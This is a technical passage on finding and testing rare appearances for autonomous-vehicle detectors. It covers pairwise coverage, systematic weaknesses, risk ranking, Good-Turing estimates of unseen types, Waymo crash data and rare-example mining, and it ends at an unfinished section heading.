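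Running 20 tests instead of 2,160 saves a lot of work, but 20 images can cover at most 20 of the 80 combinations of pose, clothing and carried object. The team never tests the other 60 or more, which may well include a person in a costume crouching beside a bicycle.

The method comes from software engineering. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testing combinations of two to four factors can reveal more than 90% of software failures. Because such tests can miss a fault that occurs only when more factors combine, the paper recommends adding random tests.

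The 90% figure may not carry over well to detectors. In ordinary software, a bug that depends on two settings usually appears whenever both are present. A detector might find one costumed person with a ladder but miss the next because the background or viewing angle is different, so one image per pair is weak evidence that it can handle that pair.

### Pairwise coverage in real datasets

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driving scenes at the car supplier Bosch. One scenario, a child crossing the road at a junction with traffic lights, had ten attributes, including the time of day, the state of the road and the child's contrast with the background. These gave 11,520 combinations, and ruling out wet or icy roads without reflections left 9,216. A free program called PICT covered all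 321 valid pairs with 21 tests, all triples with 73, and all four-way combinations with 210.

The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs. PICT could build on these, so it needed only 15 new tests. In another experiment, the team described roads and lanes with 15 attributes, which gave 1.8 trillion combinations but needed just 420 tests. When they added road surface friction as an attribute, at most 63 more tests restored full coverage. This matters for rare appearances because analysts will keep thinking of new attributes, and they can add them without starting again.

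Gladisch and colleagues also compared the 21 tests with random ones. A random set of 21 missed about 28 pairs on average, a set of 50 missed about three, and a set of 100 usually missed none. They meant the random sets to imitate undirected driving, but such sets probably cover the pairs much faster than real driving would. Their results fit a draw in which every value is equally likely, whereas on real roads some values are thousands of times rarer than others. A car driving around will record many adults in ordinary clothes before it records a person in a costume, let alone one with a ladder.

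They then measured the coverage of two public datasets. Neither had detailed descriptions of its images, so they used the annotators' labels and treated each class as an attribute with two values, present or absent.

| Dataset | Images | Pairs to cover | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

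In theory, 13 images could have covered all the pairs in Cityscapes. Some gaps are trivial, such as those caused by labels that have the same value in every image, but others are real, such as the absence of tunnels from the validation images.

These percentages are based on counts of class labels, so they don't measure rare appearances, and a dataset could reach 100% without a single unusual pedestrian. The demonstration shows that the calculation works at this scale. To use it for unusual forms, a team would need labels for clothing, pose and carried objects, which driving datasets rarely include.

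Later work has mostly refined the measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset, and compares datasets by the combinations that appear in one but not the other. A team could use this comparison to list the pairs that occur in its test images but never in its training images. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a variant called *k-projection coverage*, which uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations.

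Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used this variant along with other methods to improve the test images for a stop-sign recogniser. The recogniser scored worse on the enlarged test set, which they took as a sign that the new images exposed real weaknesses. Because they combined the methods, the result does not show how much coverage contributed. Their attributes were weather, lighting and size, and they left the sign's age and condition for more realistic applications. They also note that the measure can suggest absurd images, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to filter the suggestions by real-world likelihood.

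How a team divides up its attributes also affects what full coverage guarantees, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose a team wants to test four garments in five poses, with each garment in a plain, patterned and reflective version. If it treats the garment versions as 12 values of one attribute, covering them in every pose takes at least 60 tests. If it uses separate attributes for garment and surface, 20 may be enough, but the set may never show a reflective jacket on someone crouching. Both sets have full pairwise coverage. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by coverage alone.

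### A costume is not one value

The value "costume" is the bigger problem for rare appearances. "Lying" describes a fairly narrow range of poses, but "costume" includes dinosaurs, ghosts, bananas, cardboard robots and designs that nobody has made yet. The covering set treats them all as the same. If the team films a ghost costume in each of the five poses, every pairing of a pose with "costume" counts as covered, even though the detector has never been shown a banana costume.

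Listing each costume as a separate value adds many tests and still misses any costume not on the list. With 50 costumes and three other types of clothing, pairing each of the 53 values with five poses takes at least 265 tests, compared with 20 when all costumes count as one value. Tests can therefore cover every listed attribute and still miss some appearances. This gap is largest for the attributes that matter most here, such as clothing and carried objects.

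*CIT4DNN* combines the internal variables of an image-generating model instead of named values, so it needs no list of costumes. However, those variables may not correspond to anything a tester could name.

### Grouping by what changes

Nobody can list every form, so most methods group them. A team tests a few members of each group and assumes that the results hold for the rest. One approach groups forms by how they differ from the object's ordinary appearance.

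| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Outline | Person in an inflatable costume; dump truck with its bucket raised |
| Surface | Pedestrian with reflective strips; blue stop sign |
| Pose | Person crouching; overturned truck |
| Attachment to another object | Person carrying a bicycle; pickup behind a tow truck |
| Setting | Person sitting on the roof of a van; stop sign on the back of a lorry |

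With this grouping, a new costume doesn't need its own entry because it fits under outline, surface or both. Different groups may also need different remedies. More varied training images may help with an unfamiliar outline, but when a stop sign is on a lorry, the car has to work out that the sign does not apply.

### Grouping by the response

A team can also group forms by how the car should respond. The car should treat a pedestrian in any costume, whether a ghost or a banana, as it would any other pedestrian. The developer can therefore write one requirement for all of them, and annotators can label them all "pedestrian". The team can then decide much more easily what counts as a pass, even for a costume that nobody has thought of yet.

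Some unusual forms do change how the vehicle should respond. Someone with a long ladder needs more room than someone without one, especially if they turn round. The vehicle should avoid a worker holding a stop sign, and should also stay stopped because of the sign. The motionless dinosaur from Pittsburgh is not a person, but the vehicle should still avoid hitting it.

Grouping forms by the driving response they require cannot show whether the detector will recognise a new member of a group. A person dressed as a ghost and a person dressed as a banana require the same response, but the detector works from the image, where the two share hardly any colours or shapes. Grouping by response is therefore useful for setting requirements, but test images have to be chosen by what changes in the appearance.

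### Does one success predict the next?

Grouping by appearance saves work only if members of a group tend to succeed or fail together. Some evidence on this comes from studies of *systematic weaknesses*, which are groups of images that share a recognisable attribute and on which a model does much worse than average.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to label each image with attributes from a fixed list. A search program then checks every attribute and every pair of attributes for high error rates. The paper first tests this method on an image classifier and about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The classifier correctly chose "person" for 94.4% of the photographs, but the seven worst groups all involved hats. According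 to the dataset's own labels, it failed on 69% of women in hats and about half of young people in hats. It often labelled these pictures "artifact" instead.

The hats show the risk of testing only one member of each group. If a tester had picked one picture of a woman in a hat, the classifier would have had a 31% chance of succeeding, and the tester might have marked the group as passed even though the classifier usually fails on it. With three pictures chosen at random, it would have succeeded on all of them only about 3% of the time.

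However, hats are not necessarily rare in the training data. The classifier's training labels were inconsistent, and some pictures of people were labeled as an object in the picture. The study therefore shows that errors can cluster around something a person wears, but it doesn't show that rarity caused this cluster.

CLIP's own mistakes can hide a weakness. If *P* is the share of images labelled "hat" that really show one, the error rate that a tester observes is roughly:

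observed error = *P* × error(with hat) + (1 − *P*) × error(without hat)

With *P* at 50% and true error rates of 60% and 6%, the observed rate is only 33%. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how reliable the labels were, then used those estimates to correct the error rates. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true 69%.

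They then examined models trained on driving and railway images, leaving out pedestrians who appeared very small. A detector trained on BDD100k, an American driving dataset, missed about 6% of pedestrians overall. In the worst of its five main weak groups, which contained 14% of the pedestrians, the corrected miss rate was 22%. For a model trained on Cityscapes, the figures were about 1.5% overall and 10% in the worst group. The weak groups for these two models involved partly hidden pedestrians, skin colour and clothing colour.

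At an error rate of 22%, a single test would usually succeed, and ten tests in a row would all succeed about 8% of the time. One success is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the group. A failure is more informative because it gives the team a reason to test similar forms.

A broad group can also contain very different cases. In the American night tests of reflective clothing, the Mazda slowed for a dummy in a reflective jacket but never for one with reflective strips, though both belong under "surface". The networks tested in Graz recognised wheelchairs almost perfectly but did much worse on crutches. Some weak groups are so narrow that an analyst wouldn't think to define them. RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023) mentions one that researchers found with generated images: small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest.

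The method of Gannamaneni and colleagues could find such a group only if its attributes were on the list from the start. They compared it with three programs that need no list and cluster images by how a neural network represents them. These programs found groups with very high error rates, but it was hard to say what the images in each group had in common. The group that one program ranked first contained 64% of all the classifier's failures, which is too broad to tell a developer what to collect. Developers need a description to order more training images, but a description again relies on human categories, which may not match the detector's weaknesses.

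On this evidence, the five appearance groups are a reasonable way to spread tests across different kinds of change, but they do not justify running only one test per group. A team should test the members of each group that differ most from each other, and split the group if their results diverge.

### Ranking what remains

Even after grouping, a team will have more forms than it can film or collect, so it has to decide which come first. The usual approach is to estimate the risk from each form:

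risk = exposure × chance of a dangerous misperception × severity of the harm

*Exposure* is how often the car meets the form. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum for a model's overall risk, multiplying each group's probability by the model's average loss on that group. The paper also mentions *controllability*, meaning whether someone can still prevent the harm. In a car without a driver, this may depend on the other person, like the truck driver in Taiwan who jumped out of the Tesla's way.

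Moustafa and colleagues argue that even small errors in very rare groups can greatly increase the overall risk. This does not follow from their sum, because a group's low probability also reduces its contribution. The claim can hold if the group is rare in the training data, which makes a miss more likely, but common on the road, as with winter parkas when the dataset was recorded in summer. The two frequencies therefore need to be kept separate.

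Suppose a fleet meets 100 people with ladders and one overturned truck per million miles, and that it dangerously misjudges 1 in 1,000 of the people and 1 in 5 of the trucks. That makes 0.1 dangerous errors per million miles for people with ladders and 0.2 for overturned trucks, so the trucks rank first if the harm is equally severe. But if the true error rate for people with ladders is 1 in 200, the count rises to 0.5 and they rank first. To rule out a rate of 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, the team would need about 600 tests without a failure for every form on the list.

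Exposure is difficult to estimate because it varies widely with place and date. A yearly average would make costumes look negligible, but a car in an American suburb may meet dozens on Halloween. ASAM wants its format to let engineers measure how often attribute values occur, but someone still has to collect the data. A fleet that counts unusual pedestrians with its own detector will undercount those the detector misses.

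Severity is easier to judge but is little help in ranking forms within a class. Hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is likely to be fatal whether or not the person is wearing a costume. Severity is more useful for comparing classes or roads, such as an overturned truck on a motorway and a damaged sign in a car park.

The chance of misperception is the hardest to estimate, because measuring it requires many examples of a form that is on the list precisely because examples are scarce. Moustafa and colleagues suggest accepting a model's performance on a group only if there is a high probability that it meets the target:

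P(performance ≥ target | group) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the risk of error that the developer will tolerate, such as 5%. A group that falls short is classed as either a confirmed weakness or a lack of data. Costumes would be classed as a lack of data after only three tests with costumed pedestrians, even if all three succeeded. It would then make sense to collect more test images, since the team cannot yet rank costumes.

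### The reasonable driver as a cut-off

A ranking by total risk favours common forms, just as the average training loss does. A developer could lower its total risk while its cars remained much more dangerous to wheelchair users than to other pedestrians. Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a law professor, argue that lower overall risk is not enough for an automated vehicle to be acceptably safe. They say it must, among other things, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and driving negligently.

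They propose defining negligence by treating the automated system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human, and holding the manufacturer responsible. They compare the computer driver with a reasonable driver, who is attentive and unimpaired, rather than with the average one. It is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable driver would in similar circumstances, no matter how good its record is otherwise.

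A safety team can set a cut-off by asking whether an attentive driver would recognise the form and react in time. If so, the car should handle it too, whatever its rank. Czarnecki suggests a similar comparison with a careful human driver for the hazards in his catalogue.

A court or jury would apply the cut-off after a crash, so developers have to guess the decision in advance. The cut-off may also be too lenient for a car whose lidar can detect a person in the dark before any human could.

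The standard removes very few rare appearances from the list, mostly hard cases that an attentive driver might also fail to see in time, such as someone in dark clothes lying on an unlit road. People recognise almost all costumes, carried bicycles and overturned trucks at a glance, so these stay on the list however rare they are.

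## How can analysts estimate what they have not yet seen?

A team can rank only the forms on its list, so it also needs to know how much the list leaves out. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) explained why this matters by comparing two imaginary worlds. In both, an automated car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its developer fixes every type of surprise that turns up in a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman chose that distance by assuming one critical mishap per 100 million miles and testing for up to ten times that distance.

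### Two worlds with the same failure rate

The first world has 100 types of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each type about ten times in a billion miles of testing and, with luck, fixes them all. The second world has 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The overall rate is the same, one surprise per million miles, but a billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of the types. Fixing these leaves 99% of the original rate, so the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the rate this way would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

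The numbers of types in this table follow from Koopman's figures if surprises arrive at random.

| After a billion test miles | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different types among them | 100 | About 995 |
| Types met only once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after all fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

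The arithmetic assumes that each fix works and helps only with its own type. A detector retrained on ghost costumes might also get better at banana costumes, which would make the outlook in the second world better than the arithmetic suggests. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says that generalising from recorded cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But it also says that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe if the real world has a *heavy tail*, meaning a huge number of rare events that together make up a large share of the risk.

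A developer can tell which of the two worlds it is in long before the billionth mile, because surprises repeat early in the first world. After 20 surprises, or about 20 million miles, the chance that at least two are of the same type is 87% with 100 types and 0.2% with 100,000.

Unusual appearances on real roads probably include some that are fairly common and a great many that are rare. The common ones will repeat early whether or not there are many rare ones, so a few repeats are weak evidence that little remains unseen. The share of sightings that have not repeated is more informative.

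### Counting what has turned up once

Statisticians call the probability that the next case is of a type never seen before the *missing mass*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. They were trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their estimate, now called Good-Turing, needs only two numbers:

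missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of sightings and *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a team picks one of its *N* sightings at random and sets it aside, the chance that its type is absent from the remaining sightings is *f*₁/*N*, because that happens only if the team had seen the type once. The next sighting on the road is much like the one set aside, so the chance that its type is new is also about *f*₁/*N*.

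A second formula, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the number of types that exist. The statistician Anne Chao published it in 1984, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

number of types ≥ types observed + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If many types have turned up once and few have turned up twice, the survey has only begun to sample the rare ones.

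Suppose a team finds 5,000 unusual pedestrians, vehicles and signs in its recordings and sorts them into 400 types, of which 150 appear once and 50 appear twice. The missing mass is about 150/5,000, or 3%, so about three of the next hundred unusual sightings should be of a new type. Chao1 gives a total of at least 400 + 150²/(2 × 50) = 625 types. By this estimate, the team has missed at least 225 types, more than a third of the total, but they make up only about 3% of the unusual sightings its cars will have.

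The 3% estimate of the missing mass is more reliable than the Chao1 estimate of the number of types. Suppose there were another 10,000 types, each making up one in a billion sightings. The team would almost certainly have seen none of them, so its counts and its Chao1 estimate would not change, even though the true number of types would be far higher. The missing mass would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

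Chao1 can also be very unstable. In Koopman's second world, a billion miles would show about 990 types once and five twice, which gives an estimate of about 99,000 types, close to the truth. If chance produced three repeats instead of five, the estimate would be about 164,000, and with eight, about 62,000. The Good-Turing estimate would stay close to 99% in each case. According to the bounds cited in *NOVA* (2026), its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so four times as many sightings should about halve it.

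A type that has appeared only once is also a risk, since the detectors tested on CODA learned little from a single example. The same method estimates that types seen exactly once should account for about 2 × *f*₂/*N* of future sightings, which is 2% in the invented example. With the missing mass added, about 5% of future sightings should be of types for which the team has at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) turns this idea into a measure for deployed machine-learning systems, with a threshold for the minimum amount of data each condition needs.

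### When to stop collecting

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked how much driving a team must record before it can stop. They treated this as a *coupon collector's problem*, which is like estimating how many random football stickers a child must buy to fill an album. Each type of driving scenario, such as a lane change or a car cutting in, corresponds to a different sticker.

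The method starts with the known types and how often each appears in the recordings. The analyst then adds one imaginary, unseen type and chooses its frequency. A computer draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. This gives the number of samples that would be enough to find every type in, say, 99% of the runs. If the team already has more samples than that and no new type has appeared, it can stop collecting data.

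Hauer and colleagues tried this on four lists of scenario types. The last three columns show how many samples are needed for 99% confidence, depending on how rare the imaginary type is.

| List | Known types | Rarest known type | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, early | 15 | 2.5% | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| Highway, later | 45 | 0.3% | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
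| City, early | 6 | 0.19% | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, later | 30 | 0.01% | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |

The number of known types hardly matters, because the rarest type determines how long the collection takes. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, the simulation is barely necessary, because the required number of samples is about 4.6 divided by that type's frequency. This gives 46,000 samples for 1 in 10,000 and 460,000 for 1 in 100,000. The two highway figures in the last column are about 11% higher, for no obvious reason. The later highway list came with 50,000 samples, enough to rule out a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, but the team would need about ten times as much data for 1 in 100,000.

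Three of the four lists are fictional. The early city list uses real American driving data, but its six types were defined by hand, so no new type could emerge. The experiment therefore shows how the calculation behaves but gives little evidence of how many kinds of scenario exist.

For rare appearances, the rule would almost never let a team stop. A type seen only once gets an estimated frequency of 1/*N*, so the team would need about 4.6 × *N* samples to be 99% sure of seeing it. At that level, a list fails if any type on it has fewer than five sightings. The invented list of 400 forms has 150 types with one sighting each, so it fails. That result is correct, but Good-Turing is more useful here because it also estimates how much is missing.

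Later studies have mostly examined broad traffic scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the coupon-collector method to categories obtained by clustering highway data. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether a collection of scenarios covers all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Answering that requires a description of the domain to compare the collection with.

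*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how uneven class frequencies can be, even in simulated traffic. The study divided 1,104 hours of simulated driving into 113,767 segments and classified them under several schemes. Under one scheme, 15 of the 175 classes observed contained three-quarters of the segments. Under another, 97% of the possible classes had appeared after about 59,000 segments, and the remaining 54,000 did not include the one class still missing. The researchers knew it was missing because their scheme defined every possible class in advance, but no such scheme exists for costumes.

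### What can distort the counts

Good-Turing and the coupon-collector method both treat each sighting as independent of the others. But sightings by a fleet are often linked, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says it is clearly incorrect in general to assume that exceptional events reach the cars of a fleet independently.

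Linked sightings can make a list look much more complete than it is. Suppose a second car filmed the same person or object a minute later for 75 of the 150 types seen once. If the team counts these as new sightings, *f*₁ falls to 75 and *f*₂ rises to 125. The estimated missing mass drops from 3% to 1.5%, and the Chao1 estimate drops from 625 types to about 420, although the team has learned nothing new. The team can avoid this error by counting each person or object once, however many cars record it.

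The estimates also assume that the world stays the same. A missing mass of 3% based on recordings from January to September is a poor guide to what cars will encounter at Halloween. Some forms are concentrated in one place as well as one season. Koopman's examples of the local knowledge that automated cars need include Anthrocon, an annual convention in Pittsburgh where many visitors wear full animal costumes. A fleet could collect millions of sightings in Phoenix without narrowing this gap. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains.

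A harder problem is deciding what counts as a type. The estimated missing mass is zero if the team puts all 5,000 sightings into one type called "unusual", because no type has then been seen only once, and 100% if it treats every sighting as its own type. Other ways of dividing the sightings can give any answer in between. Analysts would learn almost nothing about costumes from an estimate based on Czarnecki's catalogue, because it has a single entry for costumed pedestrians.

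Ideally, a detector would be equally accurate on every form within a type. Analysts rarely know in advance where to draw the boundaries between such types, as the evidence on systematic weaknesses showed. Using finer types is more cautious, but each type has fewer sightings, so the team needs more data to reach the same missing mass. A team could at least calculate the estimate with both coarse and fine types and report both results. Comparing two fleets or two years makes sense only if the team uses the same rules to divide types in both.

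The counts also leave out whatever nobody noticed. Suppose the team finds unusual forms with software that overlooks 20% of them, all belonging to types it never detects. The 3% then applies only to the other 80%, and about 22% of all sightings actually come from types missing from the list. The software may well overlook the same forms that the car's detector misses, especially if both were trained on the same data. People could estimate the true share by checking a random sample of the recordings by eye, though they would need to look through a lot of ordinary traffic.

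False sightings distort the estimate in the opposite direction. A shadow or a badly drawn box may look like a new form, and because such errors seldom repeat exactly, they add to the number of types seen once. *NOVA*, a paper about scientific discovery by AI, likewise states that if some of the items counted are invalid, the Good-Turing figure is an upper estimate of the valid ones still unseen.

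### Does the list have to be complete?

Many safety engineers would say that a car does not need a complete list if the total harm from everything missing is low enough. The international standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which covers dangers that arise without any component breaking, follows this approach. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it requires the chance of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour to be "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that the number of unknown scenarios is not itself a measure of risk.

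Koopman agrees on the principle. He thinks the safety question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the risk from the rest acceptable, not whether they can catch every one. He expects that to take at least a decade, if developers can do it at all.

This reply is sound. The two-worlds argument explains why fixing surprises one by one may barely improve a car, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the car was to begin with. If the second world had one dangerous surprise per billion miles instead of one per million, its long tail would matter much less.

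Estimating how often a fleet will dangerously mishandle a new type takes more than the missing mass. Suppose a fleet encounters an unusual form every 1,000 miles and 3% of these are of a new type. It then encounters a new type about every 33,000 miles. If it dangerously mishandles 1 in 100 new types, it makes one such error about every 3.3 million miles. Good-Turing estimates the 3%, which is the missing mass, but not the 1 in 100. A team could estimate that rate from its own logs, which may show how the car handled each known type the first time.

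A claim that total harm is low also needs evidence, which is hard to collect when the harm comes from a long tail of rare hazards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident that a car is safe may cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the available evidence suggests that it is. Besides good evidence of low total harm, Koopman and Widen want cars to meet regulators' requirements for risk at a fine-grained level, which a car with a good average could still fail to meet.

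### The record of Waymo's robotaxis

The best evidence on total harm comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which works out to about three instead of about 58. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers.

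*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check for the insurance institute IIHS. Robotaxi companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish enough mileage data. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

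In 271 million miles of city driving, Waymo's cars must have met many people wearing costumes or carrying bicycles and other odd loads. Mistakes with unusual pedestrians can account for at most seven injury crashes in this comparison. This is good evidence that, on these streets, rare forms of pedestrian have not caused enough injuries to cancel out the cars' other advantages. It does not show that the detector recognised these forms, since a car can avoid something it has mislabelled or ask a remote assistant for help.

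Analysts can learn very little from the totals about any single form. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pedestrians carries a ladder and human drivers are no more likely to hit them than other pedestrians. Out of 93 expected crashes, fewer than 0.01 would involve a ladder. If Waymo's cars were fifty times as dangerous as human drivers to people with ladders, the expected number would still be below 0.5, and the most likely result would be no such crashes.

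Waymo acknowledges that its fleet has also driven too few miles to compare death rates. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, analysts could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one per 90 million miles. A type of surprise that occurs once every 100 billion miles, as in Koopman's second world, would have had a 0.3% chance of appearing. Calculating the confidence limits also treats crashes as independent, but all the cars running a given software release share its faults. Waymo's totals combine many releases, and Koopman (2025) cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience.

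New cities are a further test. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

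The San Francisco figure also depends heavily on the comparison used. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found a 35% reduction. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars did not operate. In both studies the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so neither compares Waymo with the attentive driver Koopman and Widen have in mind.

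Both studies leave out freeways. The closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered in the autumn of 2026 were on freeways, so comparisons like these would not have counted those errors even if they had ended in serious crashes. Waymo also notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

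## How are rare forms found in recorded driving?

A fleet's crash totals provide little information about any single form, but its recordings may contain many examples that are hard to find. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo recordings from eight cameras that each take ten pictures a second, or 288,000 an hour in total. Annotators of SearchAD, the dataset of 90 rare categories, spent more than a minute per picture on average (Embacher and colleagues). At one minute per picture, one person would need 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, to check an hour of driving. Checking only one picture per second from one camera would still take 60 hours.

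Existing labels rarely help developers find rare forms, because annotators have labelled only a small part of fleet recordings and have rarely marked odd forms. The dashcam videos in Czarnecki's catalogue were easier to find because someone had already noticed something odd in them and shared them. Nobody has done that for a fleet's own recordings, so developers use software to select a small share for people to examine.

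### Scoring how unusual an object is

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo developed *Rare Example Mining*, which looks for unfamiliar objects without anyone having to name them first. They tested it on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for a random tenth of the training scenes and hid the labels for the rest, which then served as an unlabelled archive. The method has six steps:

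1. Train a detector on the labelled tenth.
2. Run the detector on all the scenes and extract a *feature vector* for each object it finds. This is a list of numbers from inside the network that summarises what it has computed about the area in the object's box. The team compressed each list to ten numbers.
3. Fit a *normalizing flow*, a model that estimates how crowded the feature vectors are around any given point.
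4. Give each object a rarity score, *r* = −log *p*(*x*), where *x* is its feature vector and *p*(*x*) is the estimated density at that point.
5. Send the objects with the highest scores to human labellers, who check that each object exists and label its whole *track*, meaning the same object throughout the scene. The software then removes other detections of that object, so that one strange truck does not use up the budget.
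6. Label everything else automatically and retrain the detector on the combined data.

The team limited itself to 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those in the archive. It counted tracks instead of frames because labeling an object through a whole scene takes annotators less work than labeling it frame by frame.

A normalizing flow works by learning a reversible transformation that turns a complicated cloud of points into a simple bell-shaped one. Feature vectors of vehicles form an irregular cloud, perhaps with one dense cluster for saloon cars and another for vans, and no simple formula gives the density at each point. The density of a bell curve is easy to calculate. If *z* is the transformed version of *x*, the density at *x* follows from:

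log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(d*z*/d*x*)|

The first term depends on how close *z* is to the centre of the bell curve. The second corrects for stretching, because points that the transformation has spread apart were originally closer together.

Suppose each vector had only one number, and ordinary cars formed a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow could then learn *z* = 2 × (*x* − 5). A typical car at *x* = 5 lands at the centre and gets a rarity score of about 0.2. A vehicle at *x* = 7 lands four standard deviations away and gets about 8.2. With ten numbers and several clusters, the transformation has to be more complicated, but the score means the same thing.

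Earlier researchers fitted flows directly to image pixels. These flows sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, apparently because they learned how neighbouring pixels relate to each other instead of what the image shows. Using the detector's features avoids much of this problem but makes the rarity score depend on the detector.

### Where five detectors disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tried a variant without a flow. They trained five detectors with the same design on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. For each object, they calculated the variance of the five confidence scores, counting a miss as a score of zero. If all five detectors give an object 0.9, the variance is zero. If they give it 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the variance is 0.14, which is high for scores between 0 and 1.

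Detectors may disagree about objects that are hard to detect as well as rare ones, so the team kept only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points. This removes many distant or hidden objects, but an overturned truck first seen 60 metres away can still qualify once the car gets closer.

Jiang and colleagues used vehicles more than 7 metres long to test whether the methods found rare objects. They reported average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

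| How the team chose tracks | Long vehicles among them | Average precision on long vehicles after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.355 |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.7% | 0.353 |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% | 0.478 |
| Flow | 30.6% | 0.483 |
| Flow, without hard objects and with better automatic labels | 31.9% | 0.571 |

A detector trained with human labels for every scene reached 0.602.

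Choosing tracks by disagreement alone (second row) yielded five times as many long vehicles as random choice, but the retrained detector was no better on them. Removing the hard objects raised precision to 0.478. In another test, the team used the hidden labels to choose objects the detector got wrong or was uncertain about, and precision on long vehicles was only 0.341. Collecting a detector's mistakes is therefore not enough, because many of them may be hard cases that do little to improve it.

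Mining accounts for only part of the rise from 0.355 to 0.571, because the last row also used better software to label the remaining tracks. That software alone raised precision from 0.350 to 0.419 without any extra human labels. It is fairer to compare random choice with the flow using the same automatic labels. Precision then rises from 0.355 to 0.483, which is still a large gain. When the team doubled the share of tracks labeled by people to about 6% and kept the better automatic labels, precision reached 0.612, slightly above the detector trained entirely on human labels.

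### Do long vehicles stand in for costumes?

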